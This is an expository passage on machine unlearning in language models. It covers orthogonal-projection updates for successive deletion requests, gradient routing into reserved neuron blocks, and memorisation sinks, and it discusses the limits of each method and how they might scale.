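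Even if an update changed only the right weights, its effects would not be confined to the target knowledge, because every input passes through the whole network. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) make this argument about successive deletion requests in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. They tested an existing method that encourages each request to change different weights, and it failed to maintain both forgetting and utility as requests accumulated.

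Belieni and colleagues instead project each update so that a layer's output on previously forgotten text stays the same. This holds, whichever weights change, if the update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every earlier input x. In practice, the method stores only the main directions of those inputs and does not cover paraphrases, so some interference remains.

### Storing knowledge apart during training

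Filters and weight selection both have to work around overlaps that training has already created. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to prevent the overlaps from forming. A developer who might later want to remove virology would proceed as follows:

1. Reserve a block of neurons before training.
2. Label the virology text in the training data.
3. Train as usual, but mask the gradients so that labelled text changes only the reserved block.
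4. Delete the block, then train briefly on other text to repair any damage.

Cloud and colleagues report that the method can concentrate a capability in the chosen block even when the labels cover only part of the relevant data. This matters because nobody could label every sentence about viruses in a large collection of web text.

Ghosal and colleagues proposed memorisation sinks in 2025 for passages that occur many times in the training data. Each passage has an identifier that activates its own set of extra neurons whenever the passage appears. The exact wording can then build up in those neurons, while the shared neurons learn the grammar and vocabulary that the passage shares with other text. Deleting the extra neurons should remove the wording without harming the model's general use of language. Ghosal and colleagues trained models at the billion-parameter scale and reported that the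 memorised text was well isolated.

Both methods require the developer to set aside capacity, keep labels or identifiers for the data, and decide what might need removing before anyone asks. A virology block doesn't help if the next request is to remove a newspaper's articles. Deleting a block can also remove too much, because knowledge of vaccines may end up in the same block as knowledge of dangerous viruses. A fact that appears in thousands of unrelated documents, such as the capital of France, has no obvious block of its own.

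Neither method can separate the knowledge in a model that has already finished training. The masks control where new updates go, but the old knowledge is already spread over shared weights. A developer could put new facts in a separate adapter and delete it later, but this would remove only what the adapter had learned. Separating the older knowledge would require retraining the model, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

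Experiments at around a billion parameters do not establish whether the advantage of separate storage over GA grows with model size. The nearest evidence is from Glarou and Jaggi, who found that gradient ascent during pre-training worked better in larger models, but their method did not store the medical knowledge separately. With separate storage, a larger model could set aside a bigger block using the same fraction of its weights, but it might also learn the same facts from unlabelled text in more ways.
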